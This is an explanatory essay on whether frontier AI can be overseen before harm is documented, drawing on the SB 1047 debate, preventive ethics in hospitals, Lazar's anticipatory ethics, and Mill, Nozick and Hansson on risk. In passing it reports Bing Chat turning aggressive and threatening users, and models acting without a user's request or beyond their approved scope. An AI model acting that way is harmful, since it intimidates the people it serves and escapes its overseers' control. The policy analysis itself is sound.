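# Justifying Oversight of AI Systems Before Any Harm Has Been Documented

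## What it means to oversee AI before harm is documented

Pre-emptive oversight means reviewing or regulating a technology before anyone has documented the kind of harm at issue. Drug makers, for example, must test a new medicine before selling it, whether or not anyone has reason to think it hurts patients. People disagree about whether governments should treat frontier AI in a similar way. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Supporters of early oversight argue that some of the possible harms are too grave to wait for. Opponents argue that a government owes the public and the industry some evidence of harm before regulating.

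### The dispute over SB 1047

The two positions clashed in California in 2024 over a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some costly modifications of those models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.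 This exclusion is a test of marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests for critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling such harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have had to report any "safety incident" to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year.

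Nobody could point to a critical harm that an AI model had caused, and opponents of the bill emphasized this. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that no standardized tests yet existed to tell developers whether a model could cause critical harm, so the bill based legal duties on guidance that nobody had written. Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House sent a joint letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as saying the bill was "skewed toward" extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks. *Pitfalls of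 Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the sentence about scientific evidence to this joint letter.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) denied that the risks were hypothetical. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had identified helping people with biological and other weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. To the objection that standards were missing, he answered that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never legislate.

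Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, for reasons that differed from Lofgren's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by cost and computing power, but he argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the public might then feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

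Newsom did ask for "empirical evidence and science", but a test of what a model can do is also empirical, so this is a weaker demand than asking for evidence of harm. That month he also asked a group of academics for a report on the question. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count "not only observed harms" but also simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence that should guide policy. In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor bill that centres on transparency. He had accepted pre-emptive oversight in principle while rejecting one version of it, and Lofgren's objection was more fundamental than his.

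### From hazard to documented harm

Lofgren and Wiener disagreed partly because she used "risk" to refer to harms and he used it to refer to capabilities. Lofgren called discrimination a demonstrable risk because it was already happening to people. Wiener called the risk of engineered pathogens well documented because testers had seen models come close to the necessary skill.

A hazard is a property that could cause harm under some conditions. A model's ability to coach an untrained person through making a pathogen is a hazard even while the model is on a locked server. Risk combines the chance that a hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack with the model's help is 1 in 10,000 per year and that the attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the developer restricts the model to a few vetted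 laboratories, the risk falls without any change in the hazard.

Often nobody has reliable numbers for that calculation. In the strict sense, uncertainty means that no one can give well-grounded probabilities to the outcomes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is true of the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match people at nearly all mental tasks. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, they argue that there are no past data against which to calibrate a forecast. Bommasani and colleagues say only that experts disagree about how likely powerful AI is to cause severe harm. This disagreement leaves legislators without an estimate that all sides accept, though it does not prove that a good one is impossible.

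Unlike hazard, risk and uncertainty, which concern what might happen, a near miss is an event that has already happened. It could have caused serious harm but caused none, or only a small part of it. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the police caught them before they could run it, that would be a near miss. Real examples are often less clear-cut. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Casper and colleagues present this as a warning but concede that the program could not directly harm anyone. It counts as a near miss only if we assume that a more capable system might behave the same way.

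An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as when someone uses an image generator to make a fake pornographic picture of a classmate and passes it round. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also separates actual from potential harm. Its definition of an incident, as reproduced by the website beSpacific, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system leads to them directly or indirectly. The OECD uses "hazard" for events as well as properties. A serious AI hazard, in the wording given by the trade association techUK, is an event that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. Some of these events are near misses in this report's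 vocabulary.

Harm is documented once somebody has recorded it and traced it to the technology, with evidence that others can check. Blackmail with AI-generated sexual images had been documented before the California vote. Lofgren, Eshoo and six other signatories (2024) cited a June 2023 Reuters report in which the FBI described this blackmail, when they contrasted speculative misuse with misuse that people could already demonstrate.

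These distinctions affect which events a register of incidents will contain. *Senate Bill No. 1047* counted an event as a "safety incident" if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been harmed. This could happen, for instance, because someone had stolen the weights, technical controls had failed, or a model had acted without a user's request. The OECD would not call such an event an incident until harm followed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the successor bill narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to those that actually result in harm. Two states with the same thefts and failures in a year could therefore differ widely in their records, with one listing many incidents and the other none.

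### Three meanings of "no documented harm"

An official may find no documented harm because no harm occurred, because harm occurred but no one recorded it, or because someone recorded the harm but never connected it with the technology.

The most likely reason no mass casualties from AI had been documented in 2024 is that none had occurred. Soon after the veto, the AI policy newsletter Transformer noted that the world had yet to see AI help amateurs design bioweapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. Deaths on that scale are hard to overlook, but a model's contribution to them would be easier to miss if the attackers had left no trace of using one.

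Harm is more likely to go unrecorded when injuries are small, scattered or invisible to the people who suffer them. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program, for example, will usually not learn why. Observers also disagree about how much evidence of discrimination exists. Lofgren thought the evidence ample, whereas Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser quoted by Casper and colleagues, said there had been no "massive evidence" of it. They may disagree partly because some forms of bias are easier to measure than others. Casper and colleagues note that researchers can readily catch a language model making openly hostile statements about a group and train it to stop, but that subtler associations survive the training. Company secrecy also limits what gets recorded. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong with Bing Chat, so outsiders know that the program misbehaved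 but know little about why.

Untraced harm is visible damage whose origin is unclear. A hospital may have a full log of an attack on its computers but no way to tell whether the attacker wrote the code alone or with a model's help. *Senate Bill No. 1047* would have required developers to take reasonable care that investigators could reliably attribute a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to that model. Its 72-hour reports would have partly addressed the other problem, events that nobody outside a company hears about. Opponents who argued against the bill because the record of harm was thin were therefore also opposing some ways of improving that record, although several of them did not object to those provisions.

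### Review, restriction and liability

Under liability law, a court makes the responsible party pay after someone suffers harm. The technology trade association NetChoice (2024) published a coalition letter objecting that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse", in effect arguing that the law should act on the wrongdoer at the time of the wrong. Liability has the advantage of leaving harmless activity alone, but it misses harms that nobody notices or that a court cannot trace to a defendant.

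SB 1047 combined the two approaches. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeated violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. Most of the grounds for the penalty were harms that had already happened, such as death, injury or property damage. An imminent threat to public safety also qualified, so the Attorney General could have sought a penalty before any harm occurred.

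Oversight before harm occurs can take the form of review, which includes testing, record-keeping, auditing and reporting, or the stronger form of restriction, which forbids someone to build or release something. Most of SB 1047 was review, as its supporters stressed. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) pointed out that the bill contained no licensing regime. Wiener noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recommended licensing, a more invasive approach than the bill's. But the bill's ban on release at unreasonable risk was a restriction, and critics were right to treat it as one.

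Lofgren and Eshoo accepted some oversight before harm had occurred, but opposed the bill's restrictions. They asked the Assembly to reject the bill, arguing that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law. In the same letter they supported its protections for whistleblowers and welcomed its public reporting requirements, because reports would reveal more about the "true risks" of frontier systems. Oversight and restriction are hard to separate completely, since reviews cost money and a test that uncovers a dangerous capability creates pressure to act on it. One proposal, which Transformer discussed after the veto, explicitly links the two. Developers would plan and test from the start, and restrictions would begin only if the tests found a capability that everyone had agreed in advance would trigger them.

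### The burden of proof

Under deep uncertainty, the burden of proof alone may decide whether an AI model is released. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side must produce the evidence, and who loses if nobody can. Suppose a developer's tests can't establish whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen. On the same evidence, the model goes on sale if the regulator must prove it dangerous, but stays in the laboratory if the developer must prove it safe.

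SB 1047 would have required developers to produce tests, records and audits as evidence, but an Attorney General seeking a penalty would still have had to show in court, as plaintiffs ordinarily must, that the developer had broken the law. The standard was reasonable care, which a court would have judged partly by comparing the developer's precautions with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*, that is the default standard of the common law, and it does not require anyone to prove a model safe. Drug makers face a heavier burden because they must show that a drug is safe before they may sell it.

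Lofgren was talking about a different burden, the one on lawmakers who want a new law. After the veto, she repeated in a statement on the House Science Committee Democrats' website that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Someone who accepts that burden might want strong proof before a legislature bans a model but much less before it requires a test.

The California dispute leaves open whether early review of frontier AI can be justified when the developers subject to it have not yet caused the harm in question. It also leaves open whether the absence of documented harm counts in favour of such review, against it, or neither way. As of late 2026, some kinds of harm, such as mass casualties from an AI-assisted weapon, remain undocumented. Others, such as sexual deepfakes and fraud, were already being documented before SB 1047 reached Newsom, and the events of 2026 have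 added to that record.

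## Preventive ethics in medicine and anticipatory ethics for new technology

A hospital ethics committee traditionally waits until someone brings it a case. For example, a family may want doctors to take a patient off a ventilator after an operation, while the neurosurgeon thinks it is too soon. In 1993, Forrow, Arnold and Parker argued in *Preventive ethics* that hospitals should also look for the recurring causes of such disputes, including the structure of the institution and patients' unrealistic expectations, and change them before the next dispute arises.

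Preventive ethics resembles pre-emptive oversight of AI, with two differences. It tries to prevent conflicts over values, which do not always cause injury, and hospitals usually learn what to prevent from disputes they have already had many times.

### From the single case to its causes

*Preventive Ethics for the Managed Practice of Medicine* (McCullough, 1998) divided preventive ethics into three tasks for doctors: finding the potential for conflict built into their practice and institution, planning how to prevent it, and managing well the conflicts that still occur. These tasks are in line with an approach McCullough had developed with the obstetrician Frank Chervenak. He compared doctors who wait for ethical conflicts with doctors who wait for their patients to fall ill.

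McCullough's own example was managed care, the American system in which insurers and hospitals on fixed budgets give doctors a financial reason to spend less on patients. A doctor who earns more by making fewer referrals has a conflict of interest whether or not any patient has complained. McCullough proposed that the institution tell patients when they enrol that their doctor's income depends on how many referrals, expensive prescriptions and hospital stays the doctor orders. It should also tell them that the arrangement is to some extent a social experiment, which may harm people in ways nobody foresaw. The doctor should then explain how the payment arrangement affects the treatment being considered. McCullough thought that anger and distrust were already spreading among patients, but he could identify the conflict from the payment rules alone.

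The Veterans Health Administration, the largest integrated health system in the United States, made preventive ethics part of its routine work. *IntegratedEthics* (Fox, Bottrell and colleagues, 2010) explains why the agency's ethics centre abandoned the older committee model. The share of US hospitals with an ethics committee had risen from 1 percent in 1981 to over 90 percent in 1998, but the committees spent most of their time on clinical cases, especially end-of-life cases, and few had to meet any standard or measure their results. After a 12-month demonstration in 25 facilities, the agency introduced a new programme in all 153 of its medical centres from early 2008. The programme has three parts: preventive ethics, consultation on individual cases, and training for leaders.

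*Preventive Ethics*, the agency's 2007 staff handbook by Fox, Bottrell and colleagues, treats a dispute like the one over the ventilator as a single case. If consultations about neurosurgery patients keep going the same way, the problem is in how the hospital works, and a small team should look for the cause.

### The six steps of the ISSUES method

The team follows a method called ISSUES, which stands for identify, study, select, undertake, evaluate and sustain. In one of the handbook's examples, a hospital was failing to record possible surrogates within 72 hours of admission. Surrogates are people who can make decisions for a patient who is too ill to make them.

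To identify an issue, the team collects complaints and consultation records and asks whether each problem involves uncertainty or conflict about values, and whether the hospital's practice falls short of best practice. Not knowing who may speak for an unconscious patient meets both criteria. The team then states its goal as a result, in this case a larger share of patient records that name a possible surrogate, rather than as an activity such as training clerks.

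To study the issue, the team diagrams the admission process, from the clerk through the nurse and doctor to the social worker. It looks up the relevant professional standards and laws, and counts how many recent records name a surrogate in time. If 60 of the last 100 do, the goal might be to reach 90 in 100 within six months.

To choose a strategy, a team first identifies the causes of the problem. In the handbook's example, nobody had trained the clerks to ask for next of kin, and nobody had updated the nurses' worksheets. The admission procedure did not require nurses to check the entry, the computer issued no reminder, and patients without a surrogate were not automatically referred to a social worker. The agency's patient safety office rates a simpler or standardized process among the stronger remedies, software in the middle, and training and new policies among the weaker, even though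 training the clerks looks like the obvious fix. When another team tried to increase counselling around HIV tests, teaching staff the policy was not enough. Changing the electronic record to track counselling and remind staff worked far better, and the improvement lasted.

Suppose the team therefore decides to make next of kin a required entry. To undertake the plan, it first decides how to check that nurses fill in the entry and that doctors can then reach somebody entitled to decide. It then tries the new form on one ward. To evaluate the plan, it compares the new count with the old one and looks for side effects, such as nurses typing any name to get past the screen. To sustain the change, the hospital writes it into standard procedure, extends it to other wards and keeps checking. At one facility, a national software update deleted the local reminder, and staff would have returned to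 their old habits if nobody had noticed.

The handbook's model report of a finished cycle falls short of this advice. Staff in a spinal cord injury programme had formed friendships and romances with patients, and the team aimed to produce guidelines on professional boundaries within six months. It did so on time and recorded that as the result. By Fox and colleagues' own standards, producing guidelines is an activity, not an outcome, and a policy is one of the weaker remedies. The report contains no count of improper relationships before or after the guidelines. A law that makes AI developers write a safety protocol could likewise be counted a success once the protocols were written, whether or not they reduced harm.

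### What the trials tested

A randomized trial that Schneiderman and colleagues published in 2003 provides some evidence that ethicists can help in intensive care. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, reports that the team offered ethics consultation for 276 patients in seven US hospitals and compared them with 270 others. The benefit appeared among patients who died in hospital, 173 in the consultation group and 156 in the other. Among these patients, those with a consultation spent fewer days in hospital (P = .01), in intensive care (P = .03) and on a ventilator (P = .03), according to *Clinical ethics consultations*, a 2022 review. A P value of .03 means that, if consultation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3 trials in 100. Schneiderman's team called the care of patients who died in hospital "nonbeneficial".

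A shorter stay would be a bad result if consultation had hastened preventable deaths. About 63 percent of the consultation group died in hospital, compared with 58 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a 2022 review of reviews that also covers ethics consultation, likewise reports no effect on mortality. It estimates that consultation shortens intensive care stays by an average of 1.21 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 2.25 days.

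The patients in Schneiderman's trial already had a treatment conflict when they enrolled, so the result supports having ethicists respond to disputes, as committees did before anyone proposed preventive ethics.

Andereck and colleagues (2014) tested earlier ethics consultation for patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at one US hospital. They assigned 174 patients to proactive consultation and 210 to usual care, according to the 2016 review *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit*. In the proactive group, an ethicist reviewed each case without waiting for a request, contacted the patient, relatives and staff, and checked for known sources of conflict, such as a patient who could no longer decide or a religious constraint on treatment. Where trouble seemed likely, the ethicist supplied information, helped people talk to each other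 or raised the question of resuscitation. *Do we understand the intervention?* (2019) attributes the five-day threshold to the team's experience that longer stays bring ethical difficulties.

So even this form of prevention relied on earlier conflicts to decide whom to approach. It is also harder to test than a response to open disputes, because many long-stay patients would never have had a dispute anyway. Suppose one such patient in ten would have had a serious dispute, and consultation prevents half of these disputes. Then only one patient in twenty benefits, so a trial needs far more people to detect the effect. Neither trial tested the veterans' programme, which changes hospital procedures instead of sending an ethicist to the bedside.

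Hospital managers who want proof before paying for an ethics service put its supporters in an awkward position. In *Making the (Business) Case for Clinical Ethics Support in the UK*, Machin and Wilkinson (2020) describe their attempt to persuade the board of a hospital trust in north-west England. They found bold claims that such services raise patient satisfaction and staff morale, but often no clear causal link, and little evidence on savings. They noticed that the board's template, which required applicants to state the return on investment, encouraged them to promise more and more. It also pushed applicants to name problems that the service would permanently solve, although ethical dilemmas recur. Preventive work is also hard to prove effective because there is little to observe when it succeeds.

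### Review of research before it begins

Medicine has a form of compulsory review that applies before anyone is hurt. A scientist who wants to test a drug on volunteers must first submit the plan to a committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. The board weighs the risks against the expected benefits and checks that participants will understand what they are agreeing to. It can demand changes or refuse permission without evidence that the scientist or the drug has ever harmed anyone.

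Governments adopted the system after abuses, however. In 1972, the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for decades to observe the disease. The Service had begun requiring prior review of the research it funded in 1966, while that study was still running. In 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which put review boards into law.

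Research review thus takes place before each new study, but it was introduced after medical research had already caused harm. Its history supports the claim that harm by some members of a profession can justify checking all of them in advance. For AI, that argument supports review aimed at kinds of harm already documented, such as sexual deepfakes, but gives much weaker support to review aimed at preventing mass casualties from an AI-assisted weapon.

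Researchers have long complained that review boards delay useful work. Suppose a new treatment will save 1,200 lives a year and review of the trial postpones its adoption by two months. Two hundred people then die who would have lived, and nobody can identify them. Defenders of review answer that scrutiny can vary with risk, and US rules exempt some low-risk studies and allow quicker approval of others. This is a good answer to a sociologist who has to wait months to send out a harmless questionnaire, but a weaker one for a promising trial of a dangerous drug, which gets the full review because the drug is dangerous.

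### What is left when there is no history

A regulator who applied the veterans' method to frontier AI would have trouble with the first step. Fox and colleagues tell teams to be cautious about any issue without "clear evidence that an ethics quality gap really exists", and to avoid vague organizational problems altogether. For AI, this would put biased hiring software, where auditors can compare outcomes between groups of applicants, ahead of engineered pathogens, where there are no earlier attacks to count and little settled practice to measure a developer against. Lofgren's complaint about missing test standards raises the same problem, since nobody can say how far a company falls short without an accepted standard.

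McCullough's method of finding conflicts applies better to AI, because he inferred them from how an institution pays and manages people. A company that profits from releasing a model, and also judges whether its own tests show the model to be safe, has a conflict of interest before the model has hurt anyone. The handbook's list of warning signs includes similar evidence, such as performance measures that reward the wrong behaviour and missing or contradictory guidance, neither of which requires a past case. This reasoning shows where judgment may go wrong, but it can't show how often it does or how bad the consequences would be. It therefore makes a stronger case for letting outsiders see the tests than for forbidding the release.

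The later steps of the method also apply to AI, because they produce the history that a new system lacks. A developer can decide what to measure, release the system to a few users, and keep monitoring it after wider release. However, a small trial reveals common problems sooner than rare ones. It might show that a model gives bad medical advice once in fifty conversations, but it would probably miss the one user in ten million who wants to make a pathogen. Testers have to test directly whether the model could help such a user.

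Hospitals that adopt frontier AI are an intermediate case because the systems are new, but some of the ways staff misuse computers are already familiar. In *AI Ethics 2.0*, a July 2026 editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Liao and Blumenthal-Barby urged hospitals to set up governance before harm occurs and without waiting for legislation. They focus mainly on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a pilot project at Oxford University Hospitals, for instance, one agent summarizes cancer patients' records, another determines the cancer's stage, and a third drafts a treatment plan for doctors to review. Hippocratic AI's agents telephone patients to arrange screening and follow-up, and have logged over 115 million patient interactions across more than fifty health systems.

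Liao and Blumenthal-Barby give four reasons why approving an AI system once is not enough. It may change after approval, act beyond its original scope, interact badly with other AI systems, or be safe in one ward but dangerous in another. They want each hospital to have a standing body that keeps reviewing AI systems after approval and can suspend or withdraw them. Only 18 percent of health systems have an enterprise-wide AI governance strategy. Hospitals should also write their incident response plans before deployment, let clinicians report failures without penalty, and demand audit rights in their contracts. Professional associations should require members to show that they understand the tools.

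The editorial's proposals closely match McCullough's three tasks, although it never mentions preventive ethics. It looks for problems in how hospitals buy and use AI, proposes structures to prevent them, and plans for the failures that will happen anyway. It cites no patient harmed by an agent. Its evidence concerns the people who use the tools. In a systematic review that Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite, clinicians dropped their own correct decisions in favour of bad computer advice in 6 percent of cases. A preventive ethics team would recognize this as a recurring problem, and it gives hospitals a reason to check how doctors use the new agents, though it is much less informative about what several agents might do to one another.

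### Anticipatory ethics and the technological horizon

Where a technology has no record to learn from, some philosophers turn to anticipatory ethics. They study its likely moral problems while people can still change the design, and reason from how the technology works and where people will use it. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends this approach in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. He thinks a field especially needs it when four conditions hold:

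- technical progress is rapid;
- little time may pass between a discovery and its use across society;
- the possible outcomes range widely, from very good to very bad;
- people have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI clearly meets the first and third conditions. He calls the second contentious because, as Narayanan and Kapoor have pointed out, research often takes a long time to become a product. He answers that AI companies already supply or finance much of the software people use, so a new model can reach billions of people as an update. The evidence from hospitals is mixed. Companies had placed agents in dozens of health systems by mid-2026, but in a survey that Liao and Blumenthal-Barby report, 43 percent of health systems were piloting agents and only 3 percent had moved them into live clinical work. Lazar expects AI to spread overnight in some fields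 and slowly in others. Waiting for evidence is less risky in the fields where it spreads slowly.

For the fourth condition, he compares AI with human cloning. An ethicist can advise on whether scientists should proceed with cloning, but can't adjust the process to suit human values. AI developers can build safeguards into an agent, and an ethicist who foresees a problem can tell them which ones it needs. That is an advantage, but the developers control most of these safeguards, and an ethicist still has to persuade them or a legislature to adopt them.

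Lazar limits the method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and society. Within it, the ethicist asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if a plausible extension of today's systems gained a certain capability, without trying to predict how things will turn out overall. For example, AI agents that can run errands online for their users will work in an economy dominated by a few large platform companies, so Lazar expects the agents to push towards a further concentration of power. He does not claim that power will become more concentrated, since other forces may push the other way.

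An argument of this kind identifies a hazard and a mechanism but gives no probability, so a regulator can use it to decide what to test for or monitor, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

Lazar's example of success is research on discriminatory machine learning, in which software trained on past decisions treats disadvantaged groups unfairly. He argues that the harm has been less severe than readers of the research might have feared, and he credits the researchers. They showed that careless use would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against using systems that nobody could repair.

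Lazar's account is plausible, but he does not measure the harm or estimate what it would have been without the warnings. Discrimination often goes unrecorded, so the modest total may partly reflect poor records. The researchers also did not always act before products were on sale. Lazar says they intervened "ex ante (or at least early)", and *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the best-known studies in his bibliography, examined products that companies were already selling. The example shows that early research can identify a bias and suggest remedies, which is useful even if nobody can say how much harm it prevented.

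### Hype, determinism and failed predictions

Critics object that discussing the dangers of very powerful AI means accepting the companies' claims about its power, and so advertising for them. Lazar replies that saying what would follow if AI gained some capability can't plausibly add to hype. But Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), a critique of speculative ethics about nanotechnology, had already argued that writers tend to drop the "if". They begin by supposing that a technology might one day become possible, go on to the moral problems it would raise, and end up treating those problems as urgent, as if somebody had shown that the technology was coming, which takes attention from the present.

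Nordmann's point weakens Lazar's reply, because a journalist or a senator can drop the "if" when repeating a careful conditional claim. The technological horizon is a better defence because it requires writers to explain how today's systems could plausibly acquire the capability, the step Nordmann accused speculative ethicists of skipping. A test showing that a model is close to a dangerous skill would meet this requirement, but a story about a machine with unlimited powers would not.

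Lazar denies that concern for future harm must take attention away from present victims. He says that whether one campaign hurts or helps another is an empirical question. He is right that nobody can settle it by assertion, but that applies to his side too. Lofgren and her colleagues called SB 1047 skewed towards hypothetical risks. Their complaint was about how one bill divided its effort, and a general argument for anticipation doesn't answer it.

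Critics also accuse anticipatory ethics of technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's effects on society from its technical properties alone. Lazar concedes that many forecasters have made this mistake. Some expected online recommendations to trap everyone in political echo chambers, and others expected text from language models alone to destroy democratic institutions. In both cases the reality proved more complicated. Lazar tries to avoid the error by asking how laws, markets and habits will shape the use of a technology.

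The poor record of prediction is a more serious objection. Lazar admits that people are bad at forecasting complex social events and that futurists are rarely held accountable for their mistakes. Conditional forecasts reduce this problem by claiming less, but they are also harder to refute, since one fails only if the condition comes true and the consequence does not. In April 2025, Lazar still thought AI agents might stall for years because they were too unreliable. Now that companies have begun to deploy them, researchers can look for the concentration of power he warned of.

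Where the horizon lies is a matter of judgment, and Lazar's critics may set it nearer than he does. He suspects that even transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, lies within it. His reasons are that such AI may well arrive within a decade, that it will probably resemble today's systems and come from today's leading companies, and that the large structures of society are fairly stable. He accepts that the effort would be neither feasible nor urgent if AI or society were going to look very different by then. He also recognizes that forecasts that assume the rest of society will stay the same are risky when the technology could change everything. For transformative AI, he proposes that people prepare standard procedures now and adapt them as they learn more, which would let a government act early without having to accept any single prediction.

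## Whether risk alone can justify oversight when nobody has been harmed

Anticipatory ethics can help a government decide what to test for, but not whether it may interfere with a company that has hurt nobody. The same question arises when a driver races through a town at twice the speed limit and hits no one. Most people would let the police fine him. But his drive harmed nobody, so if the state may interfere only to prevent harm to others, it isn't obvious what justifies the fine.

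### Mill on poisons and the unsafe bridge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of the principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but Mill did not require that the harm had already happened. He wrote that only "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference, and added that it does not always do so. For example, someone who wins a post in a competitive examination damages the losers' interests, but society rightly does not interfere.

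Mill thought governments should take precautions against crime before anyone commits it. He also warned that they can abuse this power more easily than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. The warning applies strongly to general-purpose AI, since a model's skill in chemistry or persuasion may help a criminal as well as a student.

Mill's main example was the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it, but they also buy it for useful purposes. Mill would therefore make sellers label it and record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. Buyers without a prescription might have to bring a witness. The records and witnesses would provide evidence for a later investigation. He rejected a general permit system, in which every sale would require a doctor's certificate,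 because honest buyers would always pay more and would sometimes go without.

These rules apply even to a seller who has never sold poison to a murderer. But Mill's readers knew that people committed murder with poison, so this kind of harm was already documented, as it was with the review of medical research.

Mill's other example was a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the officer should only warn him, since he alone can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. This restriction protects a person's freedom to risk his own life, but the speeding driver also endangers other people, so a warning is not enough. A warning may likewise be enough for an adult who asks a chatbot about his own diet, but it would not protect the people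 an engineered pathogen would infect.

For some common activities, Mill would restrict people only after they had caused harm. He would leave a drinker alone until that person had committed violence while drunk, and then penalize them for getting drunk again. Most uses of AI resemble drinking because they rarely endanger others and a general restriction would burden millions of harmless people.

### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

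Mill did not say how probable the damage must be. The libertarian philosopher Nozick looked for an answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and did not find one. He pictured each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He considered whether a risky act crosses that boundary when its expected harm, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds a fixed amount. But under a theory of natural rights, stealing even a penny is a violation. The theory sets no minimum for harms that are certain, so it provides no principled way to set one for harms that are only possible.

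Without such a line, a society can treat a risky act in three ways:

- forbid it, and punish people who do it even if nobody is hurt;
- permit it, provided that whoever does it compensates the people actually hurt;
- permit it, provided that whoever does it compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

The speeding driver would pay a fine under the prohibition, but nothing if he had to compensate only the injured. If he had to compensate everyone exposed to the risk, he would owe a small sum to each pedestrian he passed. Nozick thought this last arrangement was the fairest in principle but far too expensive to run. Compensating only the injured is cheaper, but some people could not afford to do it. Forbidding them to act punishes people who may never hurt anyone, while letting them act means that anyone they injure may not be fully compensated.

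Robert Nozick proposed a principle of compensation. Under this principle, others may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, even though he might drive for a lifetime without an accident, but they must make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing for stopping someone from playing Russian roulette on them, or for stopping a manufacturer from using an efficient but dangerous process when it has other profitable ones. They also owe nothing to a driver they stop from speeding, since he can still drive at the limit.

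On these terms, a large developer that has to hold back one dangerous model while it sells others resembles the manufacturer. A small company whose only product is the forbidden model has a better claim to compensation, because Nozick thought it might be due to someone who loses his only way of earning a living. He admitted that the principle depends on how people classify activities, since even Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of "having fun". Still, Nozick, a leading defender of the minimal state, accepted that a government may prohibit an act because of risk alone.

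Nozick also argued from fear. If the law let anyone break a stranger's arm as long as they paid $2,000 in compensation, people would live in dread, and attackers would compensate only the people they attacked. The law may therefore forbid acts that people dread even when they expect full compensation. Many people dread an engineered epidemic in this way. But fear is an unreliable guide to danger, and a legislature that followed it might regulate whichever AI system had recently been in the news. Nozick himself wondered whether people who grew up with such threats would get used to them.

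### Whether a risk wrongs people who are never hurt

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that a risky decision can be wrong even if no harm follows. In his example, an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced before a heavy transport crosses it, despite a 50 percent chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. Judging her decision only by its outcome would make it right, which conflicts with most people's moral judgment. That standard also cannot guide anybody, because the engineer has to decide before she knows the outcome. Similarly, a speeding driver's decision is no better because he was lucky enough to hurt nobody.

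Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless something overrides it. An absolute right would end all road traffic, and so would requiring everyone's consent, because any resident could veto another's car. He therefore allows people to impose a risk if it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed. Ordinary driving meets this condition because the people it endangers also gain from being able to drive. A driver who speeds violates it because he imposes more risk than the system allows and pedestrians get nothing in return.

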